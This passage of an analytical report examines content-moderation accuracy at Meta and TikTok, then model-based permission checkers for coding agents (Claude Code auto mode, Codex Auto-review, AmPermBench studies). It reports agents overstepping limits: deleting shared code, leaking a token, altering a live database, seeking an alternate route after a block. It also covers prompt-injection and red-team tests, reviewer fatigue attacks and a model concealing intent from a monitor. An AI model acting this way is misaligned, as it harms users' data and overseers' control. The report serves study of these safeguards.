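Precision, the share of removals that are correct, is a better measure because removing less does not by itself improve it. Meta estimates it by having people label a sample of removed posts (*Precision*, 2025). Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives the first worldwide results, more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. By the middle of 2026, precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). The December 2024 estimate implies a precision of 80% to 90%, so Meta's removals have probably become more accurate, though by much less than "75% fewer mistakes" suggests.

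Meta can also truthfully say that it wrongly removes fewer than one in 1,000 of the items people post. Both figures are correct because Meta removes less than 1% of all posts. If it removed 1% and a tenth of those removals were wrong, the wrongful removals would be 0.1% of all posts. That figure describes the risk to an ordinary user, but the share of removals that are wrong should matter more to someone whose post has just been removed.

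The amount of harmful content the change let through is harder to determine. On Facebook, the prevalence of bullying rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter after the change, which Meta attributed to a spike in sharing. Violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to its work on reducing mistakes. By the second quarter of 2026, that figure had reached 0.20–0.21%, about three times the level before the change.

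Meta attributes the latest rise in prevalence on Facebook to world events, and much of the earlier rise to a change in how its reviewers label the samples. Those explanations are plausible, because prevalence also rose on Instagram and fell on Facebook for a quarter between the two rises. But Meta changed its enforcement and its measuring method in the same year, so the published figures can't show how much of the increase each change caused.

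SMEX, a digital rights group, objects that user reports are less reliable than automatic detection because they depend on individual judgment and people use reporting tools inconsistently. A closed group that enjoys hateful posts has little reason to report them. The target of an insult aimed at one person is more likely to report it and may know better than a classifier whether it was a joke.

### Language models take over review work

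Meta is now replacing many of its reviewers with language models. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026), Meta promises to switch to what it calls AI-first enforcement only where the new systems have consistently done better than existing ones in tests. Under this plan, people still write the rules, train and evaluate the models, and make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts. Meta also says it will rely less on outside contractors for moderation.

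Citing the Financial Times, Wallace (2026) reports in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway* that language models handled about half of all review requests by June, and that Meta aimed to automate at least 90% in some categories by the end of the year. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, expands this into a plan to automate nearly all review and, in the headline, to replace 90% of the staff. Automating 90% of requests is not the same as replacing 90% of the staff, since the remaining 10% of requests may take far more than 10% of the time.

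In Meta's tests, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and caught 10% more violations. Improvement on both measures is stronger evidence than improvement on one, because a platform can always reduce one type of error by moving a cutoff and accepting more of the other. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the models caught twice as many violations as people, with 60% fewer mistakes. Meta also credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% of views to 0.07–0.08% within half a year.

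These figures are averages, and the complaints concern particular groups of cases. Employees told The Guardian that the automated tools struggle with nuance, especially outside English, according to *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026). *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that some teams have shrunk to half or two-thirds of their former size. Meta says the new systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. But a system can cover a language and still judge it poorly, and an overall improvement of 13% could hide a decline in a small language.

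Several errors came at especially bad times. On October 17, Instagram suspended the account of No Kings, a US protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action, Wallace reports. A Meta spokesman first attributed this to unusually high rates of posting, sharing or commenting, which are normal during a large protest. The next day, he said that security systems had detected an AI tool reading profiles and posts. In Brazil, President Lula's campaign complained to the electoral court about restrictions on his accounts. Meta blamed technical errors and listed 17 measures it had taken, including human review within two hours of any automatic restriction on the presidential campaigns' advertising accounts. A two-hour delay is reasonable for an advertisement that will run for weeks, but it would have been too long for No Kings in the middle of a protest.

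Repro Uncensored, a monitoring group, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026, about six times the earlier rate. Some of the increase may come from more people reporting their cases to the group. Automated mistakes do come in bursts, however, whereas a large group of human reviewers would be unlikely to all start making the same mistake at once. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) discloses that one bug briefly more than doubled the number of wrongful removals in late 2025.

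Appeals are supposed to catch such errors. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the only way to appeal a wrongful ban is often more AI, which is hard to reconcile with Meta's statement that people make the final decision. Perhaps a person does make the final decision but many users never reach that stage. If a similar model decides the appeal, it is likely to misread the same posts, so appeals will mostly confirm the original mistakes.

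TikTok has also been cutting moderation staff. *TikTok cuts trust and safety jobs for second straight year* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report of about 300 layoffs in Dublin. In August, *TikTok shutters Nashville office, lays off 250 employees* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported further cuts that affect moderators. *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* (Elton, 2026) describes a turn to AI-first moderation, but TikTok did not attribute the July layoffs to AI. Automated systems already made most of TikTok's removals before this year's cuts.

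### What platforms report to the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to publish regular reports on their moderation and to file a statement of reasons in a public database for each decision that affects a user. Outsiders can therefore look up the stated grounds for individual decisions as well as the totals, although the platforms supply both.

TikTok removed 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, according to Mobile Marketing Reads' *TikTok EU users reach 178 million*. Automated systems acted on 93.8% of them without prior human review, and TikTok later confirmed 97.6% of those decisions as accurate. These figures imply about 105 million automatic removals, of which about 2.5 million were wrong, or nearly 14,000 a day.

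Comparing TikTok's 97.6% with Meta's 91% or 92% would be unfair to Meta. TikTok's total covers the EU and includes comments, many of which may be easy to judge, and its percentage describes only automated decisions. The comparison depends even more on what "confirmed" means. If TikTok checked a random sample, the figure measures precision, but if it counts every removal that isn't successfully appealed as accurate, the figure mostly measures how seldom people appeal.

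Appeals are common. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026), published in the law journal eucrim, reports that users in the EU had contested 165 million moderation decisions with the platforms, which reversed about 30% of them, or nearly 50 million. Users can also go to independent dispute bodies, which, according to the article, reviewed more than 1,800 cases and overturned the platform in 52% of the disputes they resolved.

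One of these bodies, Appeals Centre Europe, decided against the platforms even more often, overturning them in more than three-quarters of its early decisions, according to TechBuzz Ireland's *Appeals Centre Europe’s First Transparency Report Shines Light on Social Media Mistakes*. In some of those cases, the Centre ruled for the user by default, without seeing the content, because the platform never sent it. The Centre also takes disputes about harmful posts that a platform has left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026), so its reversals include both wrongful removals and failures to remove harmful posts.

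### Why reversals don't measure the error rate

The platforms' 30% reversal rate covers only decisions that someone contested, as with the appeals against UnitedHealth's denials. Suppose a platform removes 1,000 posts, 90 of them by mistake. If one in ten of the wronged users appeals, and one in fifty of the others, the platform receives 9 justified appeals and about 18 unjustified ones. If it judges every appeal correctly, it reverses about a third of the contested removals, although only 9% of all its removals were mistakes.

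| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Removals that were wrong | 9% |
| Removals that users appealed | 2.7% |
| Appeals that succeeded | 33% |
| Removals that the platform reversed | 0.9% |

The appeal and success rates are close to those of YouTube and the EU, and the true error rate is close to Meta's, but very different error rates would fit the same appeal figures. If only one in 200 of the users who broke the rules appeals, perhaps because the platform has made appealing more tedious, the success rate rises to 66% with no change in the platform's decisions.

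The share of removals that a platform reverses misleads in the other direction, because it counts a removal as correct whenever the user gives up, never notices or does not know how to appeal. Here it makes the platform look ten times as accurate as it is. Neither figure includes harmful posts that stayed up, since there was no removal to appeal.

Appeals are still useful for finding particular faults. If appeals against decisions under one rule in one language suddenly start to succeed, something has probably broken, and the platform may learn this within days. To measure how often it is wrong overall, a platform has to sample its decisions at random, as Meta does for precision.

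Platforms can do this far more easily than merchants, because a platform still has the post it removed and can ask a second person to read it. But the second person works for the same company and applies the same rules, which weakens the check. Meta has also begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violations. If the measuring model misses the same violations as the enforcing model, reported prevalence will be lower than actual prevalence.

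### Posters who adapt

People who want to post banned material can keep trying until something works. A small edit can defeat a fingerprint that matches only exact copies, so platforms also use fingerprints that tolerate changes. The more change a fingerprint tolerates, the more often it matches innocent material, such as a news report that shows part of a banned video. Posters can also disguise words that a classifier has learned to recognize, or put the message in a picture or a code word that only their audience understands.

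Each removal also tells the poster what not to repeat. If a model misses 10% of violating posts and every attempt is an independent draw, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets through is

1 − 0.9ᵏ,

which passes 90% at the 22nd attempt. The poster then copies the version that survived. Once every scammer uses a wording that the model misses, removals drop to zero, which on a dashboard looks just like victory. Only a sample of what people actually see could tell the two apart, and only if the people labeling it recognize the scam.

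Platforms try to limit repeated attempts by closing the accounts involved, so attackers stockpile accounts. Meta's threat report for the second half of 2026 (Meta, 2026) describes about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan and probably stored so that they would look old and established when needed. At ten attempts per success and one account per attempt, that many accounts would get about 57,500 posts through. Attackers can also steal accounts with a genuine history. Hutchinson reports that hackers took over about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant.

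Meta argues that its new models suit areas where opponents keep changing tactics, such as scams and drug sales, because they can follow new slang and code words. That could be an advantage over a classifier that has to wait for thousands of fresh examples. In one early test, the new systems found 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. But those scammers had been adapting to the old defenses, and early tests can't measure how much the new models will still catch after scammers have spent a year adapting to them.

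Other attackers want a legitimate post to come down. They organize many people to report it, hoping that the platform treats the number of complaints as evidence or that one reviewer eventually makes a mistake. If a reviewer wrongly blocks 5% of good posts and each wave of reports brings in a new reviewer, the chance that the post comes down within 20 reviews is

1 − 0.95²⁰,

or about 64%. A platform can prevent most of this by remembering that it has already cleared the post. A model that gives the same answer every time is also immune to repetition, but if it is wrong about one such post, attackers can report every similar post and win each time. By relying more on user reports for lesser violations, Meta has made those reports more valuable to people who abuse them.

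The model's role affects how quickly people learn to evade moderation. Automatic removal gives them feedback almost at once, so they can test many versions of a post in an afternoon. Human review gives slower and less predictable feedback, but the post collects views in the meantime. Reducing a post's reach reveals the least, because the poster can't easily tell whether it was restricted or just unpopular. This also harms honest users, who can't contest a restriction they don't know about. EU law gives them the right to challenge reduced visibility, but notifying users of a restriction also alerts spammers.

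## Coding agents: a model takes over from the person who clicks approve

A coding agent is a program in which a language model writes software and acts on the user's computer by editing files, running commands and connecting to other systems. A social network can restore a post it removed by mistake, but a developer may not be able to recover a database that an agent deleted. To limit this risk, agents have usually paused before a consequential step, shown the user the command and waited for a click on "approve."

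Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, gives examples from the company's incident log. Anthropic's agents had deleted parts of a shared code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a live database. Each time the model was trying to help but went further than the user had asked, which Anthropic calls "overeager" behavior. An agent can also misjudge what a command will affect, or follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a file or web page (prompt injection).

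The person at the prompt is supposed to catch all of this, but users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approved 93% of the prompts. Anthropic attributed this to approval fatigue, so it built auto mode, in which a model does the approving.

### How auto mode decides

Most actions never reach the model. Fixed rules allow tools that can't change anything, such as those that read or search files, and commands the user has already permitted. Edits to files inside the project also go ahead, since developers can review and undo them later. Auto mode suspends the user's broadest rules, such as one that permits any Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the model's check.

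Everything else, including most commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model with instructions about what to block. The classifier first makes a fast yes-or-no check, in which it is instructed to err on the side of blocking. Actions that pass this check run. If the check flags an action, the model considers the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and auto mode blocks the action only if the second check also flags it.

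The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic withholds the agent's messages because the agent could persuade the classifier to allow an action by claiming that the user had "implicitly approved" it. Anthropic also withholds the results of commands, such as the contents of files and web pages, because attackers can plant instructions there. If a planted instruction leads the agent to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can still detect that the user never asked for that.

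Withholding so much leaves the classifier unable to judge some actions. If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked the name up or made it up. Still, when Anthropic added the agent's messages and the command results, the classifier did worse on overeager actions. When the company instead withheld the user's messages too, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

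### What the second check costs

Anthropic measured both checks on real actions by its employees' agents and on invented attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 invented attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

An action goes ahead if either of the two checks approves it, as when a person reviews only what a model flags. If the first check misses a share m of overeager actions and the second releases a share h of those the first caught, the combined miss rate is m + (1 − m)h. With m at 6.6% and the combined rate at 17%, h is about 11%, or one in nine. The second check releases these overeager actions, but it also clears about 95% of the false alarms.

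Whether that is a good trade depends on how common overeager actions are. If they make up one in 1,000 of the actions checked, then over 10,000 actions the second check lets through one more overeager action and prevents about 810 wrongful blocks. Most developers would accept that if the extra miss meant some lost edits, but not if it meant a lost customer database.

The 17% miss rate comes from about nine misses among 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found the 52 actions in sessions where an employee had refused the action or a later review had flagged it, so the sample leaves out any overeager action that nobody noticed.

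In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's shared history. Independent tests with unclear permissions check for this weakness more directly.

### OpenAI's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

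Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, works inside a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections it can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second agent that decides whether to approve Codex's requests to go outside the sandbox.

In an illustration based on 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, the sandbox allowed 9,280, and the other 720 would each have interrupted the user under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of those and denied 7. After four of the denials, the main agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user. The share of actions that reached a person fell from 7.2% to 0.03%.

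In tests on invented overeager actions, Auto-review missed 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. The two rates aren't directly comparable because Anthropic tested auto mode on real actions, which may be harder to judge than cases that researchers write to be dangerous.

Auto-review also approved 99.1% of a sample of requests that users had approved. This is a weak test of false blocks because it assumes the users were right. If some users clicked without reading, some of the 0.9% that Auto-review refused may have been correct refusals.

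Auto-review gets more information than Anthropic's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible messages and relevant command results, and can look things up. This lets it check where a job name came from, but also exposes it to text planted by an attacker. The coding tool Cursor has a similar reviewer, which can open a script before deciding whether the agent may run it. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor's reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and that about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

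### The study of 1,053 testers

To justify replacing the user with a model, a company has to show that the model does at least as well as the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an August experiment that tested how well users do. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never actually ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

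The testers refused 13.6% of the commands, and auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the rest of this table follows from that.

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Letting either auto mode or the testers block a command would have stopped only 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. The testers approved 95% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 86% of all the commands, so the cases that were hard for the model were somewhat harder for people too.

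Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's refusal rate stayed flat. The drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. If the testers who clicked fastest got through the most prompts, part of the drop reflects differences between testers. Fatigue also can't be the main problem, because testers approved about five out of six dangerous commands even early in a session.

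Several features of the design could have made people look worse than they are:

- The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted it. They also knew less than its owner would about which files mattered.
- With one dangerous command each, nobody could become more careful after a near miss. We also can't tell whether a few careful people would have caught nearly everything or whether everyone had roughly a one-in-seven chance. A company could use the careful few as reviewers, if they exist.
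- The published results cover only dangerous commands. A tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%, so a full comparison would also need both sides' false-block rates.

On the other hand, a single dangerous command among many harmless ones is closer to real work than an experiment with many dangerous commands, because it includes the rare-target effect. The commands were also clearly dangerous, whereas a real overeager action is often an ordinary command aimed at the wrong thing, which a hurried user would probably find even harder to spot.

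People do much better under easier conditions. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse 12 requests each from an office agent. Half of the requests broke the user's instructions. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt refused 45% of these bad requests. Those who saw the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's earlier steps refused 67.5%. Those who saw the same facts organized around the likely consequence refused about 76%, though this last improvement could be due to chance.

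The better prompts also took longer to read, with a median decision time of 33 seconds for the organized evidence and 16 seconds for the conventional prompt. At those rates, the 720 requests in OpenAI's example would take 6.6 hours to review instead of 3.2. A company can realistically ask people to review requests this carefully only if something else has already settled most of them.

### Why users reject plans but approve commands

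By August, Claude Code's users were approving 97% of permission prompts. They rejected 39% of the plans the agent presented for whole tasks. Anthropic takes the difference as a sign that many people approve commands by reflex.

The 97% approval rate isn't enough to show that people approve commands because they are tired, since it would be the correct rate if 97% of the commands were safe. OpenAI's model reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it gets, and fatigue is unlikely to be the reason.

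The contrast with plans is better evidence, but users have more information when they judge a plan than when they judge a command. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that the usual prompt, a raw command on a single line, gives the least information, while plans are among the most informative things an agent presents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but authorizes whatever code the file contains. Of the 290 reports about agents and users' files that the paper examined, uninformative prompts contributed to 31 and automatic approval to 80.

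A developer may also reject a plan because they want the agent to try a different approach. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 203 developers in which 65% said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and only 34% said they did so because it was about to run a risky or destructive command. A developer who rejects many plans may therefore be good at steering the work and still miss a dangerous command.

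The survey supports this distinction. Among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without a close look. The figure was 67% among the other developers, and the difference could be due to chance. The answers are self-reported, but one would expect developers to overstate their care rather than understate it.

A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about half of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some commands run without asking. Not all of this should be read as considered consent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and that tools should not treat them as a stable preference.

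Writing rules in advance doesn't necessarily help. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise 18 actions by a simulated assistant, 7 of which went beyond the task. The published figures imply that people who reviewed every action themselves blocked about 60% of the overreach, people with automated review about 54%, and people who wrote standing rules about 40%. The rule-writers mostly chose "ask me," so the decisions came back to them, and they personally approved 133 of the 148 out-of-scope actions that went ahead.

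Yan's study is also a reason not to generalize from the 13.6% figure. When people had only 18 decisions to make and overreach was frequent, they did about as well on their own as with automated review.

### Real sessions and deliberate attacks

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

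These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't show how often harm occurs in each mode. Suppose developers run 10,000 sessions in each mode, and the safety systems flag 100 manual sessions and 300 auto sessions. About 6 manual sessions and 7 auto sessions would then contain serious harm, so auto mode would be slightly worse. Developers also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The result fits the experiment with testers, but would be weak evidence on its own.

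The classifier also has to withstand people trying to fool it. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for safety, inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first. Anthropic then gave it more context, such as whether a code repository was public, and the miss rate fell to 7%. Apollo had shared some of those attacks with Anthropic, but the classifier also improved on a set that Anthropic never saw.

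Anthropic commissioned a second test from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 prompt injections ten times each. None succeeded against three recent Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the permission checks off, so auto mode had almost no successful attacks to prevent. Attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with Auto-review, which also keeps the sandbox on. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results.

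### When asking more often lets more danger through

A cautious company might want to send every action to a person, in case the model misses something. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated what happens if that person gets tired. In the simulation, a reviewer who has already handled ℓ requests catches a dangerous one with probability

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer is perfect for the first C requests, then loses two percentage points with each further one, down to a minimum of 20%.

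Suppose a reviewer has C = 25 and a day's work includes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous. If a model sends the reviewer only the 25 most suspicious actions, including 8 of the dangerous ones, the reviewer catches all 8 and the other 2 get through. If the reviewer gets all 100 actions, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, the reviewer is still fresh for the first two dangerous actions but has only a 20% chance of catching each of the last four, because the extra harmless requests have used up attention. The reviewer catches about 5 of the 10.

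Turan ran the simulation on 125 agent actions, using a language model to score their risk.

| Requests before the reviewer tires (C) | Best share to send to the reviewer | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if the reviewer gets everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The overall pattern follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure. The exact shares also depend on an unusual set of actions. Turan labeled about two thirds of them as needing approval or blocking, so the best policy still sends most of them to the reviewer. In ordinary coding, where nearly every action is harmless, the best share to send to the reviewer would probably be much lower.

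Anthropic's testers started at about 17% and fell to 5%, while Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and never falls below 20%. With reviewers like the testers, sending fewer prompts would do little good, because most dangerous commands would get through even at the start. Fewer prompts help only if people read the ones that remain, and the prompts may also need to give them more information.

Turan's model also shows how an attacker could exploit fatigue by hiding one malicious action among harmless ones. If the system sends 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with C = 25, an attacker who adds 50 harmless actions succeeds 40% of the time. If the system sends only 26%, the attack fails until the attacker adds about 100. Adding more can still work, but a system could notice so many actions and stop the session.

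### What happens after a refusal

A person who refuses a command usually explains what to do instead. When auto mode refuses one, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without trying to get around the block. False blocks therefore do little harm, since most only require another attempt. Auto-review works similarly and instructs the agent to stop and ask the user if it has no safer alternative.

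However, an agent that keeps trying alternatives may find one that the checker wrongly approves. Anthropic describes a case in which an upload to an internal drive failed and the agent then tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked it, but an agent could try several such routes, and the chance that at least one gets through grows with each attempt. At a 17% miss rate, at least one of three independent attempts would get through about 43% of the time. Real attempts are probably not independent, because a model that blocks one attempt is likely to block a close variant.

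Both companies therefore limit repeated refusals. Auto mode pauses after 3 blocks in a row or 20 in a session, and the user gets ordinary prompts again. Auto-review ends the agent's current turn after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews. Without the second limit in each pair, an agent could keep resetting the count by taking a harmless action between attempts.

A person who takes over after a run of refusals is in a better position than someone who has clicked through 50 prompts, because they have been interrupted less and the refusals strongly suggest that something is wrong. But they may have been away for an hour and have little idea what the agent was doing. If nobody is there, as when a script runs Claude Code overnight, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent keeps working. Earlier, in March, Anthropic ended such sessions instead.

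A user can also overrule the model. In Codex, the user can approve one retry of a denied action, but Auto-review checks the retry and may still deny it. In Claude Code, the user can approve a blocked action from a list or say in the chat that it is allowed. According to Anthropic's current documentation, the message must name the specific thing that makes the action dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough without the branch name.

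Salerno and colleagues point out that refusing one action is different from ruling out a whole approach. If a developer refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent can't tell whether to delete it some other way or leave it alone. OpenAI takes the cautious option and instructs the agent not to pursue the same outcome by a workaround, but this relies on the agent to obey.

### The companies' cautions and current defaults

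Anthropic wrote in March that auto mode was a substantial improvement for people who had switched off permission checks, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who approved every action carefully. It still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems, and warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety." The August results suggest that careful reviewers are rarer than many users think, but they don't show that the model is better than a careful reviewer.

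OpenAI is similarly cautious. Trębacz and colleagues report that testers misled Auto-review into approving commands it should have stopped, and they don't expect this kind of system to provide firm guarantees. They also say it can't protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox. Auto-review doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, which made up 93% of all actions in their example.

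Despite these warnings, auto mode went from opt-in in March to the default on August 14 for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. In current versions, it is the default for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions on every plan. Manual approval is still the default for scripts that run without a user and for organizations with Anthropic's settings for protected health data. Cursor has also made its reviewer the default for new users.

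In OpenAI's Codex, a person still answers the approval prompts by default. OpenAI's *权限*, the Chinese edition of its permissions guide, recommends starting with "Ask for approval," and desktop app users must enable Auto-review in the settings before they can choose it. In Claude Code, a model answers most of the prompts for a developer who never changes a setting.

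## Coding agents: permissions the user never stated

A permission checker, such as the model that answers Claude Code's prompts, compares each action with what the user asked for. Suppose a developer types "delete the old test files," meaning only their own, and the agent finds 40 in a shared folder, 25 owned by the developer and 15 by a colleague. If the agent proposes deleting all 40, the command fits the request, and the checker can't find the unstated limit from the message.

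Looking up the owners would show that 15 files belong to somebody else, but a developer who manages the folder might want those deleted too. The checker also needs a rule about whose files the agent may delete, and only the user or their team can supply it.

### The first test with vague requests

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces AmPermBench, a benchmark of 128 tasks that tests requests like this. The agent's tasks are to delete code branches or stored files, cancel jobs on a computing cluster, or restart services. Some requests name the exact target, others give only a ticket number or a range of tickets, and the vaguest mention only that something "could use attention." A reference answer for each task lists what the agent may change, and an action that affects anything else is out of scope.

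In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent attempted 142 out-of-scope actions during the tasks, and 115 of them (81.0%) went ahead. Only 91 of the 142 reached the checker, which approved 64 of them, a miss rate of 70.3%. The checker also blocked 22 of the 69 permitted actions it saw. It therefore blocked about 30% of the out-of-scope actions it saw and 32% of the permitted ones, so its decisions were almost unrelated to whether an action was in scope.

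Ji and colleagues warn against comparing these rates with the 17% miss rate that Anthropic measured on real actions. Their benchmark deliberately puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, and they tested one agent model in one month, April 2026. They say the reference answers mechanically apply the limits in each request. A later study found that most of the limits that mattered were not in the requests.

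### 132 of 143 actions broke an unstated rule

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (November 2026), Yang, Zhou and colleagues reported results for the same 128 tasks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent built on Alibaba's Qwen models. They recorded every action an agent submitted to its checker and the checker's decision.

| Checker | Out-of-scope actions approved | Permitted actions blocked |
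|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 52 (37%) |
| Codex | 78 of 84 (93%) | 12 of 116 (10%) |
| Qwen Code | 28 of 35 (80%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |

Each checker judged a different agent's actions, so the table doesn't rank the checkers fairly. But none of the three blocked out-of-scope actions significantly more often than permitted ones, and Codex and Qwen Code blocked out-of-scope actions slightly less often than permitted ones.

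Yang and colleagues then looked for the information a checker would have needed. For 132 of the 143 out-of-scope actions, the rule the action broke appeared neither in the user's request nor in the output of the agent's earlier commands. These rules limited the agent to a particular owner, project or environment (such as development rather than live systems). In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The reference answer allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting someone else's and the checker approved.

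A sensible colleague would hesitate before deleting another person's files, even without instructions, so it is fair to criticize a checker that approves 93% of such actions. But the colleague still wouldn't know whether the deletion was allowed, and a checker that blocked every action of this kind would also stop users who do manage the whole folder.

### What changes when the user states the rule

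To test whether the missing rules caused the errors, Yang and colleagues added one sentence to each request. For a file cleanup, the sentence might permit deleting only files in the development environment that belong to the user "alex" and the project "auth." The added sentence set conditions but did not list the permitted files. They then sent the recorded actions to the same checkers again, without running the actions.

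| Checker | Missed, original request | Missed, rule stated | False blocks, original request | False blocks, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Codex has a range because the researchers ran that test twice. Its drop in false blocks could be due to chance. The miss rates for the original requests differ from those in the first table because the checkers are inconsistent. Claude Code's checker judged the same 24 actions three times and approved 13, 10 and 16 of them.

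Counting Codex's better run, the three checkers together missed 121 of the 143 actions with the original requests and 26 when the rule was stated. The models and the proposed actions were the same in both cases. A stricter cutoff can't explain the drop, because false blocks fell too.

The added sentence helped the agents even more than the checkers. When the three agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, none of them proposed an out-of-scope action. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code and from 34% to 99% for Codex. Qwen Code improved only from 21% to 49%, partly because it kept trying to write to its memory files and its checker denied those writes.

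A second model adds little protection against a missing rule, because an agent and a checker that both lack that rule will tend to make the same mistake.

Other tests support the result. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) removed the statement of what the user had authorized from a set of harmless tasks, and the share in which Claude Code did more than the user asked rose from 0.0% to 17.1%. They warn test designers that if the request spells out the limits, the agent only has to match its actions to the text, so a good score doesn't show that it can work out limits for itself.

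*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) found that clearer policy boundaries also help models that specialize in such decisions. Perplexity's model, for example, caught 86.4% of violations under one version of the policy and 98.5% under a version with examples, while its false alarm rate fell from 1.12% to 0.37%.

Real users will probably gain less than the experiment suggests, because Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the reference answers. The rules were therefore complete and correct, and the researchers did not test partial or mistaken ones. In another study they cite, the requests clarified only the terms for the environment, and agents still changed the wrong target in 40% to 49% of the runs in which they changed anything.

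### Stronger models and more context

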